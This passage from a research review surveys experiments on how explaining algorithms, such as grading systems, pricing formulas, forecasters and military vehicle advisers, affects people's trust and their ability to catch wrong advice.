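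The medium text also included the good news that grades had been corrected for harsh graders. Learners at the low level could not know this, so the two groups differed in how fair the process appeared as well as in how much they knew about it. Kizilcec acknowledges that the explanation may work only if it presents the method as fair.

An experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, supports that caution. They asked workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk to judge an algorithm that would decide who qualified for better-paid tasks, and told each worker at random that they had passed or failed. Passing raised fairness ratings more than learning that the algorithm made errors at similar rates across demographic groups. Bias lowered the ratings more when workers read a more transparent description of how the algorithm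 was developed. Describing a process can therefore lower people's opinion of a system if what they learn is bad.

Wang and colleagues' random assignment also addresses a weakness in the grading study, where disappointment depended partly on the learner. People who overrate their own essays may differ from others in confidence or ability, and either could affect how they feel about a grading system. Comparing explanation levels within the disappointed group is still fair because Kizilcec assigned the levels at random.

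### Attempts to find the effect again

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *What Are You Hiding?*, found a similar interaction with a different system. Their 41 participants wrote about an emotional experience while a meter showed how positive or negative an algorithm judged the text to be. Some also saw each word coloured according to its contribution. Afterwards, participants rated their own text, the meter's reading and the meter's accuracy on seven-point scales. The difference between the first two ratings measured expectation violation.

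Without the coloured words, the fitted accuracy rating was 7.0 when the meter matched the writer's view and fell by 1.7 for every point of mismatch. With them, the rating was 5.6 for a match and fell by 0.7 per point. The explanation therefore raised the rating when the meter was off by more than about 1.3 points and lowered it when the meter was closer. The coloured words could also reveal disagreements that the meter alone would not show, as when one writer objected, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green."

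This supports half of Kizilcec's conclusion. An explanation reduced the effect of a surprise, but the experiment had only two conditions, so it couldn't test whether a further level of explanation would have removed the benefit. The result also suggests that the lower trust among Kizilcec's satisfied learners at the medium level may have been real. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) offers a social reason for such a drop: people normally explain themselves when something has gone wrong, so an unneeded explanation can arouse suspicion.

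Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, also found that explanations can reduce trust in an accurate system. Adding an explanation lowered self-reported trust in a classifier that was right 97 per cent of the time, made no difference for one that was right 3 per cent of the time, and did not raise trust in any condition. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the human-like reasoning users assume and what the explanation shows.

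Studies of automated grading, the closest setting to the original, give mixed results. In *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems*, Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) gave students a full-text explanation of the system, a statement of its accuracy or no explanation. Neither explanation affected trust or motivation, but the difference between the grade students had estimated for themselves and the one they received had a large effect. This confirms that disappointment matters. Explanations had no overall effect, which also matches Kizilcec's result, so the study leaves open whether they help disappointed students in particular.

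*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* (2026) reports the opposite for essay grading by a language model: trust rose when learners found out about the feature-attribution method behind the explanations. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) told 81 students in an introductory computing course how an AI grader worked and how accurate it had been, and quizzed them on the explanation (*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*). These students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 among 74 students who knew only that an AI was grading them (p = 0.027). They were no more willing than the other students to let it grade them on a test. Since the explanation included the accuracy figures, the higher rating may show only that students believed those figures.

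### Setting expectations on a dating site

In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) manipulated expectations directly in an experiment with 227 participants, using a fictitious dating site. The site promised a selection of "Top Picks", normally five, and then showed two, five or ten, with a message saying whether this was the usual number. Participants received no explanation of the matching algorithm, a concise one or a detailed one. The nine combinations had about 25 participants each.

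According to the paper's abstract, detailed explanations increased trust and perceived understanding when the site delivered more or less than it had promised, while concise explanations worked better when it delivered exactly what it had promised. *To explain or not?*, a news release from Penn State, one of the universities involved, instead reports that people who got the promised five picks trusted the site without an explanation, those who got ten needed only a simple one, and those who got two needed more detail. In both accounts, detail helped when the site delivered less than it had promised.

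That finding conflicts with Kizilcec's, in which disappointed learners had the least trust when given the most information. The results may conflict because the extra detail on the dating site was about the algorithm, while the extra detail in the course was raw grades. If so, the grading study suggests that showing disappointed people the figures behind their result can lower their trust, but it doesn't set a general limit on how much of a procedure to explain.

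The dating study also covers pleasant surprises, which Kizilcec had too few cases to examine. Sun had expected people to accept a better result than promised without question, but they were curious about it too. However, the promise concerned only the number of matches, and participants could not find out whether any of them were good.

### Surprise when there is advice to judge

Kizilcec suggests giving more explanation when a result surprises the user, as do Springer and Whittaker. For a grade or a set of matches, this might prevent needless distrust. Surprise is a less reliable cue for advice, because surprising answers can be right and users may expect a wrong one. An interface that explained only surprising answers would not explain the wrong answers users expected, which they already have the least reason to check.

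Explanations may not help with surprising errors either. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people rate six job applicants from their CVs with the help of an algorithm's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate and three were far too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as the final grade and English skills, had affected each score. The charts for the inaccurate scores were also wrong. A chart might show that an applicant's grade had greatly lowered the score when the CV showed that the grade was above average, so anyone who compared the two could find the mistake.

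Participants found the wrong scores more surprising and trusted the algorithm less after seeing them. In the statistical model, surprise accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust. However, participants answered the questions about surprise and trust together, so it is unclear from the model which caused which. The charts did not make the wrong scores more surprising. People who saw the charts reported understanding the algorithm better, yet their own ratings stayed closer to the wrong scores than those of people who saw no chart. The two groups' trust ratings were practically the same.

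## Showing the formula behind a numerical prediction

Some models are simple enough for an interface to show in full. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone who reads the formula can see exactly how the model reached its prediction. The formula is the model's actual calculation, so it can't misdescribe the process as a post-hoc explanation can. This makes such models a good test of whether people use advice better when they know where it comes from. Experiments that disclosed a model's workings mostly improved people's understanding, but trust and use of the advice often stayed the same. In one case, the people who understood an algorithm best used its advice least.

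### Pricing flats with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments, which means that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. A total of 3,800 online workers estimated what flats on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, most of them with the help of a model. The short version of the model was:

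price = ($350,000 × bathrooms) + ($1,000 × square feet) − $260,000

The long version kept these numbers and added six more inputs, including the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. Participants saw a model with either two or eight inputs, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Everything else stayed the same. All participants could read all eight facts about each flat, and the researchers chose flats for which both versions gave the same rounded price, with one exception.

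In the first experiment, participants practised on ten flats and learned the real price of each. They then judged 12 new flats without feedback. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A good guess shows that someone understands the model, and a final estimate close to the prediction shows that they followed it.

The researchers used the last two flats to test whether people would notice a serious mistake. Each had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms, and the formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The flat with two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, but the short formula predicted $1,190,000. The researchers invented the other flat, which had three bathrooms in 726 square feet and a predicted price of about $1.5 million.

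| Experiment | People | Change from the first experiment | Following the model on ordinary flats | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | No significant difference | Worse with a visible formula |
| 2 | 750 | All prices divided by ten | No significant difference | Worse with a visible formula |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference | No significant difference |
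| 4 | 800 | No guessing step; a warning for half the participants | Not a planned test | Worse with a visible formula, unless people saw the warning |

People who saw the short formula were by far the best at guessing the model's predictions (p < 0.001 in both experiments that tested this), unsurprisingly, since they could calculate the answer. People who saw the long formula were the worst, even compared with those who saw no formula, which suggests that a complete explanation can be too long to be useful.

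In the planned comparison, there was no significant difference in how closely participants followed the model with a short, visible formula and the one with a long, hidden formula in any of the first three experiments (p = 0.5, 0.63 and 0.38). Participants in the first experiment reported more confidence in the short visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not recur in the second. Following either model would have improved participants' predictions. On ordinary flats, people with a model predicted more accurately than people without one, but the model alone was more accurate than both groups.

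This comparison changes both the visibility of the formula and the number of inputs. The paper's appendix separates the two. In the first experiment, the published statistics imply that people who saw a formula followed the model slightly less closely on ordinary flats (p = 0.016). In the third, which measured weight of advice, the signs of the statistics imply that people who saw a formula gave the advice slightly more weight (p = 0.001). Showing the formula may therefore affect how closely people follow a model, but not in a consistent direction.

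On the three-bathroom flat, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second). Judging from the variance tables, the gap was small, at about $37,000 (2.5 per cent of the model's price) in the first experiment and just under 5 per cent in the second. On the two-bathroom flat, seeing the formula did not significantly affect how closely people followed the model, although a later analysis found that those who saw it made less accurate estimates. Having any model also moved people's estimates towards the model's mistake, since every group with a model priced the unusual flats higher than the group without one.

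### Why the formula could hide a mistake

Participants who saw the formula had the information they needed to catch the error. The formula showed that each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price, so they could have worked out that the model would overprice a tiny flat with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the formula this way to design their test, but they were looking for a weakness in the model, while the participants were trying to price a flat.

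The published version of the paper (2021) compares the participants' position to the "broken leg problem" in research on decision-making. A model may be very good at predicting who will go to the cinema each week, but you should ignore its prediction for someone who has just broken a leg, and you can only do that if you know about the injury. The researchers suggest that the numbers in the formula drew people's attention away from the flat, so fewer noticed its odd layout.

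Another suspected cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. People who knew the short formula had guessed accurately, and because the model's prediction was far too high, so was the number in front of them. People who could not see the formula tended to assume that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower than its actual prediction, which may have helped them correct its error.

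The third experiment removed this difference by having participants estimate all 12 prices before they heard about the model. They later saw their first estimate next to the model's prediction. The people who saw a formula now did no worse than the others on the three-bathroom flat (p = 0.85). This result fits both explanations, because participants had looked at each flat without seeing a formula and also had a more sensible number to start from.

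A pilot for this experiment suggests another possible cause. Its participants saw the model's prediction for one flat before giving a first estimate for the next. Those shown the short formula gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen. They had probably learned the formula and begun to price flats with it. That is a good sign of understanding, but people who have adopted a model's rule no longer have an independent opinion to check the model against.

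In the fourth experiment, participants saw only the short model and did not guess its predictions. People who saw the formula still made smaller corrections (p < 0.001), so anchoring on one's own guess cannot fully explain this effect. For the odd flats, half of the participants also saw a message in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take it into account. The message led to larger corrections. Among participants who saw it, the formula made no difference on the three-bathroom flat from the earlier experiments (p = 0.996).

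The result was less clear for a new flat with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. With the message, the difference between people with and without the formula was no longer significant (p = 0.10), but that does not prove the message reduced it. A rough comparison of the published statistics gives good evidence that the message reduced the difference for the original flat (p about 0.01), but little evidence that it did for the new one (p about 0.19).

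The researchers attribute the harm to information overload, which is a strong term for a formula with three numbers, and they did not measure what participants looked at. The formula also leaves out bedrooms. People may have concentrated on the inputs it lists and overlooked the one that would have made them suspicious, which was then mentioned in the red message.

Warning people about unusual cases is an attractive remedy because a warning is easy to add, and the researchers propose training a second model to detect such cases. In the experiment, the warning appeared only on flats that the model had badly overpriced. A real warning system would also flag unusual cases that the model gets right, and the experiment did not test how much good advice people would then reject.

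Practice may be another remedy. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a deliberately flawed model that predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time. Participants could see a graph of how each input affected the prediction. Some graphs were implausible, such as one that showed demand rising in high winds. The researchers told participants that the model was imperfect and let them practise with feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong. On new cases without feedback, participants were off by an average of 99 bikes, compared with 121 for the model. When asked where the model was weakest, they chose the right range of values 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

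People can therefore learn to correct a model whose workings they see, at least if they expect errors and practise on them. But all participants saw the graphs, so the gain may have come from the feedback or from common sense about cycling. The experiment showed no difference in performance between participants who had a chatbot to help them read the graphs and those who had a page of written answers.

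### Better understanding without more trust

The flat-pricing experiments measured trust only with a question about confidence. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measured understanding and trust separately, for an algorithm that decided on applications to a master's programme. The algorithm was a linear model that weighed 15 attributes, such as test scores, and sorted applicants into four categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

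The 199 participants were online workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. The other four groups saw applicants' profiles with the algorithm's decisions. Two of these groups also saw a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to each decision. One group with the chart and one without it could change an applicant's attributes and see the effect on the decision.

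Participants then took a 12-question quiz on how the algorithm behaved. Some questions were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that participants could not answer from general knowledge about admissions. The control group averaged 4.6 correct answers. The chart raised scores by about one answer. Being able to change the attributes raised them by about two, but took nearly five more minutes. Participants who had both features answered about 7.5 questions correctly.

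People who could change the attributes felt that they understood the algorithm better. The chart improved people's scores but not their sense of understanding, which Cheng and colleagues suggest was because it revealed how complicated the model was. The charts in Hunsicker and colleagues' study, by contrast, improved only people's sense of understanding.

Trust did not differ significantly between any of the five groups. With about 40 people in each, the study could have missed a shift of half a point on its seven-point scale, but the participants' comments suggest why a large shift was unlikely. One thought the algorithm reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others wanted to make their case in an interview, or doubted that an algorithm could recognise an exception. These people objected to letting an algorithm decide at all, and no chart of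 its weights could have answered them. (Some also distrusted the attributes with hidden names, which appeared in all five groups.)

### Freedom to adjust the prediction

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm's predictions even when they are better than one's own. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2018 they found that letting people adjust the predictions a little partly overcame this aversion. Their participants knew nothing about how the algorithm worked, so explaining it might have worked as well, or might have worked better in combination with letting people adjust the predictions.

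Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested this with 280 people and a sound model of bike rentals that was off by about 80 bikes on average. Half of the participants saw graphs of how each input affected the prediction. One group could not change the model's predictions, the second could change them by up to 50 bikes, and the third could change them freely. Before making 20 predictions for a bonus, people in the first two groups decided once whether to use the model, and those who declined never saw its predictions.

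Of the people who could adjust the model's predictions, 73.9 per cent chose to use it, compared with 51.1 per cent of those who could not (p = 0.003). Seeing the graphs made much less difference. Of the people who saw them, 63.9 per cent chose the model, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who did not (p = 0.72). People who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, by about seven bikes, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Seeing the graphs did not noticeably change the effect of being able to adjust the predictions.

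The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the graphs. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18 in the share of people choosing the model. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. The graphs also had little chance to work, because people saw them only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the graphs described the model in general rather than the specific prediction.

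Being able to adjust the predictions led people to use the model, but few improved on it. Those who could change the predictions freely were off by 100 bikes on average, compared with about 80 if they had changed nothing. Still, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and all but one of them had been able to see its predictions.

### When the algorithm looks too simple

Explanations can also make people use good advice less. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021), 95 per cent of 450 management students said they would want to know how an algorithm that advised them worked. In the same class, students chose which spare parts a bicycle repairer should carry, with advice that was always the best possible. Those who received no explanation adopted the advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for those who learned that the algorithm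 just picked the parts with the best ratio of usefulness to weight.

The main experiment tested whether the algorithm's simplicity was to blame. The 509 participants were online workers, although the conclusions are addressed to managers. For each of ten products, participants looked at ten periods of sales, forecast the next period, and could revise their forecast after seeing the algorithm's. One group was told nothing about the algorithm, another was told that it averaged the ten periods, and the third was told that it was a neural network and given an explanation of the calculations. The algorithm's forecasts were identical in all three groups.

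| | No explanation | Simple average | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Weight of advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Average forecast error (units) | 111 | 135 | 107 |

Both explanations improved people's understanding of the algorithm. Those who learned that it was a simple average understood it best, but they used its advice least and made the worst forecasts. The other explanation increased the use of advice. All three groups would have done far better by copying the algorithm, whose average error was 66 units.

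Haubitz and colleagues also asked the two groups that received an explanation whether the algorithm was too simple or too complex for the task. Each point towards "too simple" was associated with about 15 percentage points less weight on the algorithm's advice, while ratings towards "too complex" had no significant association. But participants answered this question after their final forecasts, so some may have called the algorithm too simple to justify having ignored it.

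The advice in this experiment was always good. If it had been bad, an explanation that people only partly understood, like the neural network's, could have increased over-reliance instead.

People also had some reason to doubt the simple average. An average is the best forecast when sales fluctuate around a constant level, as they did here, but participants did not know that sales had no trend. If sales had been rising, an average would have been too low. The published version of the study, by Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022), adds an experiment in which participants learned at the start that there was no trend, and the more complex algorithm was a linear regression instead of a neural network. The three groups gave the advice similar weight, and learning that it came from a simple average no longer made people rely on it less.

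## Three levels of transparency in advice on unmanned vehicles

The pricing formula contained everything people needed to catch its mistakes, but they had to work through it themselves. Military researchers have tested displays that do this work for the user by showing the figures behind each recommendation and the totals they lead to. Their experiments are the longest series on transparency levels and the most favourable to high transparency. People who saw more detail usually made better decisions, and often made them faster. In most of the experiments, however, they improved by accepting more of the correct advice and caught no more of the wrong advice.

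In a typical experiment, one operator directs several unmanned vehicles, such as drones, boats and ground robots. For each mission, an automated adviser proposes Plan A as the best choice and Plan B as the alternative, and the operator picks one.

### The model behind the levels

Many of these experiments take their levels from the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed it for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), basing it on Endsley's theory of situation awareness. In that theory, people first perceive the things around them, then understand what those things mean together, and finally predict what will happen next. For example, a fighter pilot sees three enemy aircraft, infers their purpose from their positions and judges whether they will attack.

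The SAT model lists what an automated system should show so that its operator can do the same with the system itself.

| Level | What the display shows | Example for a vehicle planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goal and proposed action | The proposed route as a line on a map |
| 2 | The reasoning and the constraints behind it | Larger icons for vehicles that can arrive sooner |
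| 3 | The projected outcome and how uncertain it is | The expected finishing time and the chance of success |

Chen and colleagues regard the levels as different aspects of transparency and do not think every display needs all three. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. But most of the experiments add each level to the ones below it, so the amount and kind of information change together, as they did in Rai and colleagues' experiment.

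Chen and colleagues also made two predictions alongside the model. They expected transparency to bring trust closer in line with the system's reliability, rather than simply increase it, so people would trust a poor system less once they could see how it worked. They also expected more information to increase the operator's workload unless a good display made up for it.

### One mission at low and high transparency

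Researchers at the University of Western Australia ran most of the later experiments, using several versions of one task. In the version that Tatasciore and colleagues used in 2024, the participant sends one of two vehicles to a search area. A map shows both routes and three figures for each vehicle: how long it will take, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it will use. Lower figures are better, but their weights vary between missions, with splits such as 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain and show how much each changes a figure. A condition affects a vehicle only if it lies on that vehicle's route. The adviser, called the Recommender, names one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant has 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other.

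In a hypothetical mission, time has a weight of 80 per cent. The map shows 32 minutes for a ground vehicle and 20 for a drone, but a thunderstorm on the drone's route adds 15. The drone will therefore take 35 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the right choice. The Recommender mistakenly adds only 10 minutes for the storm, gets a total of 30 and recommends the drone.

At low transparency, the participant sees this recommendation and a table with a row for each of the three figures. The row for time is the tallest because time has the greatest weight. The screen does not show how the Recommender dealt with the storm, so the participant can find the mistake only by adding 15 and 20 and comparing the sum with 32.

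At high transparency, the table also labels the drone "better" on time, and a bar chart shows how the Recommender reached that conclusion. The storm symbol and the number 10 appear above the drone's bar. The bar contains the total, 30, and has a green border because 30 is less than the ground vehicle's 32. The map still shows 15 next to the storm, so anyone who compares it with the chart's 10 can see the mistake. If the Recommender had overlooked the storm altogether, the chart would have no storm symbol and the drone's bar would show 20.

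Participants can see the mistake only if they look at both the chart and the map. The chart is consistent on its own, so a participant who reads nothing else has a good reason to send the wrong vehicle. High transparency makes the advice easier to check, but also easier to accept without checking. In a tenth of the missions where its advice was right, the Recommender still made a mistake, but one too small to change which vehicle was better, so participants could not simply reject Plan A whenever they saw an error.

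### Gains at each level, and some reversals

The best results for high transparency come from Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels, and the adviser's first choice was wrong in three of every eight. At the low level, participants saw only the proposed plans. The medium level added the reasoning, such as each vehicle's speed and capabilities. At the high level, participants also saw the adviser's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

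The rates below come from a review by Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*. The sensitivity and bias figures follow from them.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Correct rejection rate | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.83 | 1.57 | 2.10 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.17 |

The reasoning helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. The notes on uncertainty barely raised the hit rate but raised the correct rejection rate by another 14 points, which Bhaskara attributes to people questioning the advice more. Participants did not take longer or report more workload at the higher levels, contrary to what Chen and colleagues had feared. Participants also trusted the adviser's decisions more at the high level than at the low one.

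Transparency may have helped people catch errors in this study because of the kind of mistake the adviser made. Mercado's adviser displayed only accurate information, but its recommendations were wrong when it lacked outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions. A note that something was uncertain could therefore prompt participants to check the messages the adviser had not taken into account. In the Western Australian task, the mistake is in the adviser's own calculation, and participants have to find it in a chart that otherwise looks convincing. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per level, so the rates for any one person are rough.

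Other studies in Bhaskara's review found that the highest level could undo the benefit of the level below it. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while an adviser recommended changes of route. People who saw the reason for a change, such as dense fog in the area, accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw no reason. Another group also saw how long ago the fog had been reported, and did no better than the group without reasons. Wright and colleagues thought the age of the report made the advice ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog may no longer be true, and the display didn't help people judge whether it was.

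Uncertainty information also had mixed effects. Selkowitz and colleagues tested how well people understood the situation of a robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. People who saw the robot's reasoning and predicted outcomes understood the situation better than people who saw only its reasoning, but adding uncertainty to the display removed the advantage. Bhaskara concluded that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome.

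Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021) then ran an experiment on managing several unmanned vehicles, which gave the least favourable result in this line of research. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency made participants more inclined to accept advice, and they rejected less of the wrong advice. Their sensitivity also fell, meaning they were worse at telling right advice from wrong. Later experiments mostly found the same shift towards acceptance but not the loss of sensitivity.

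### A more and a less reliable adviser

People may reject correct advice from an automated system they know is often wrong, and may stop checking advice from one they know is nearly always right. A display that lets them judge each recommendation separately could reduce both problems. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 193 people, who each completed 120 missions. The advice was 65 per cent reliable for half the participants and 90 per cent for the others.

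Gegoff and colleagues compared medium and high transparency. In the example above, the medium display would have included the bars and the totals of 30 and 32, but not the storm symbol or the 10 minutes that the Recommender added. Participants also had to say whether the displayed information was accurate. Accepting correct advice counted as a hit only if they also answered this correctly.

High transparency raised the hit rate from 88 to 94 per cent and cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. At the medium level, people with the less reliable adviser had a lower hit rate than people with the more reliable one, but at the high level the difference was not significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency kept the adviser's poor record from leading people to reject correct advice. This is uncertain, because a response also counted as a miss if someone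 accepted the right vehicle but misjudged the information. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from people understanding the display better, without changing which vehicle they sent.

Transparency did not reduce over-reliance on the more reliable adviser. People using that adviser rejected 67 per cent of its wrong recommendations at the medium level of transparency and 65 per cent at the high level. At the high level, people using the less reliable adviser rejected 76 per cent. The researchers suggest that participants examined the display less closely when the adviser was usually right.

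The evidence for that last difference is modest. The reported p-value of 0.02 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The effect of reliability on correct rejections also did not differ significantly between the medium and high levels (p = 0.12). The better adviser gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations, which makes the rates less precise. The researchers acknowledge that even if participants did check less, the experiment can't show whether they ignored the detail or read it without understanding it.

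People trusted the better adviser more, with an average of 3.14 on a five-point scale compared with 2.30 for the other. Contrary to the SAT model's prediction, this gap was about as large at medium transparency as at high transparency. Participants received feedback after every mission and could have learned from that alone how reliable the adviser was.

### With and without confidence information

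The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues gives the clearest comparison of low and high transparency. Its 131 students completed 100 missions at each level, and half the students started with the low level. The advice was right 75 per cent of the time.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
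| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in correct rejections. Out of 100 missions, participants accepted nearly four more correct recommendations at the high level, but still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones.

Sensitivity rose even though people caught no more errors. The hit rate rose from 86 to 91 per cent. Judging by the group averages, if people had only lowered their threshold for accepting advice, the correct rejection rate would have fallen from 72 to about 63 per cent. It was 73 per cent, so people had become better at telling right advice from wrong, and used this to accept more of the right advice.

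Participants also did well without advice. In 20 practice missions before the experiment, they chose the right vehicle 83 per cent of the time, more often than the Recommender later did. With the Recommender's help, they were right about 83 per cent of the time at low transparency and 86 to 87 per cent at high transparency. Low-transparency advice may therefore not have improved their accuracy, although they decided faster with it than in practice. If they had ignored the advice and stayed as accurate as in practice, they would have rejected about 83 per cent of the wrong recommendations instead of 72 or 73. This suggests that the advice led them to make some mistakes they would not have made alone, unless the missions with wrong recommendations were harder than the practice ones.

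Rai and colleagues' participants were in a very different position. They usually could not work out the right answer, and their sensitivity was below 0.5 at every level. A detailed explanation is probably more useful when people know how to do the task and can see the facts it should match.

About half of the participants also saw how confident the Recommender was in each recommendation. They had learned that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent, and the Recommender was right at those rates. This makes the experiment a fairer test of confidence information than the database experiment, where every score was above 95 per cent.

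Even so, people who saw the confidence labels did no better overall than people who didn't, at either level of transparency. They did use the labels, accepting 91 per cent of the Recommender's right recommendations when it was highly confident and 87 per cent when it was somewhat confident. But they also rejected fewer of its wrong recommendations when it was highly confident (64 per cent, compared with 74 per cent), so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On the highly confident missions, participants were right about 88 per cent of the time, and they would have reached 90 per cent by accepting every recommendation.

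The researchers hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt people to examine the bar chart more closely, which should have made high transparency more useful on those missions. They found no sign of this. The label changed how readily people accepted advice by about the same amount at both transparency levels.

Confidence information can help when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. When the pilots' system reported low confidence, it was right only 25 per cent of the time, so the pilots could do well by always rejecting that advice. A recommendation with 60 per cent confidence is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the label alone is no reason to reject it.

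### Six experiments together

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, ran two more experiments and pooled them with four earlier ones from the same research programme. The adviser in the new experiments was right 80 per cent of the time. Across all six experiments, high transparency on average raised the hit rate and sensitivity compared with low transparency. People also made correct decisions faster, found the task less demanding and rated the adviser higher for trust and usability. Their correct rejection rate did not improve, and they became more inclined to accept advice.

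The experiments agree, so the rise in hits is unlikely to be a fluke, but the pool doesn't cover all the research on vehicles. The four earlier experiments in the pool all found higher sensitivity, so it cannot have included the 2021 experiment in which sensitivity fell. The six experiments also share a task, a type of display and many researchers. The gain could be smaller with a worse chart, or with reasoning that doesn't reduce to a few sums. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their display saved time because it used symbols and graphs, while most earlier experiments had presented explanations as text.

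The first of the two new experiments had 73 participants and mixed low- and high-transparency missions at random. High transparency increased the hit rate from 88 to 92 per cent, but sensitivity did not change significantly and participants became much more inclined to accept the advice (c fell from −0.30 to −0.48). The second had 88 participants and presented each level in a separate block, as the earlier experiments had, and its estimate for sensitivity was closer to theirs. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that switching between displays kept participants in the first experiment from developing a consistent way to read the chart.

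Trust ratings were higher in the pooled analysis, but an average across experiments cannot show whether trust was better calibrated to the adviser's reliability. The ratings do not suggest that participants trusted the adviser blindly. In the 2024 experiment, trust stayed below the middle of the scale at both levels, even though the adviser was right three times out of four.

Tatasciore and colleagues also report that high transparency did not remove the harm to people's decisions from time pressure or a second task. Raising the stakes may do more to make people check advice. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which mistakes reduced participants' bonuses more on some missions than on others. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people verified the advice more and rejected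 more wrong recommendations when the penalty was larger. But the first 2025 experiment used the same kind of incentive and found no effect on correct rejections or sensitivity.

### The benefit after practice

The 2025 experiments also suggest that people need practice before a detailed display helps them. In the second experiment, participants completed three blocks of 50 missions: one at low transparency, one at high transparency and one in which they chose the level. The order varied, so the researchers could compare participants who had low transparency in a given block with those who had high transparency.

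In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in hit rate, sensitivity or speed. In the last block, the high-transparency group did better on all three (p = 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02). The differences were medium-sized, about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The first experiment showed a similar pattern only in hit rate. High transparency had no significant benefit in that experiment's first block, but the hit rate was higher with high transparency in the second (p = 0.03).

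If this pattern is real, short experiments will underestimate what detailed explanations can do. Rai and colleagues' participants judged only 40 questions, fewer than the 50 missions in which Tatasciore's participants showed no detectable benefit from high transparency. The benefit may be delayed because people new to the task have to learn what the map, weights and symbols mean before the bar chart can save them any work.

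The evidence that the benefit grew is weaker than it looks from the two sets of p-values. Only about 58 people contributed to each comparison in the second experiment, too few to rule out a moderate benefit in the first block. Tatasciore and colleagues compared the levels within each block but did not test whether the gap between them had widened. They found an interaction between transparency and the order of the blocks, but they attribute it to improvement with practice at every level.

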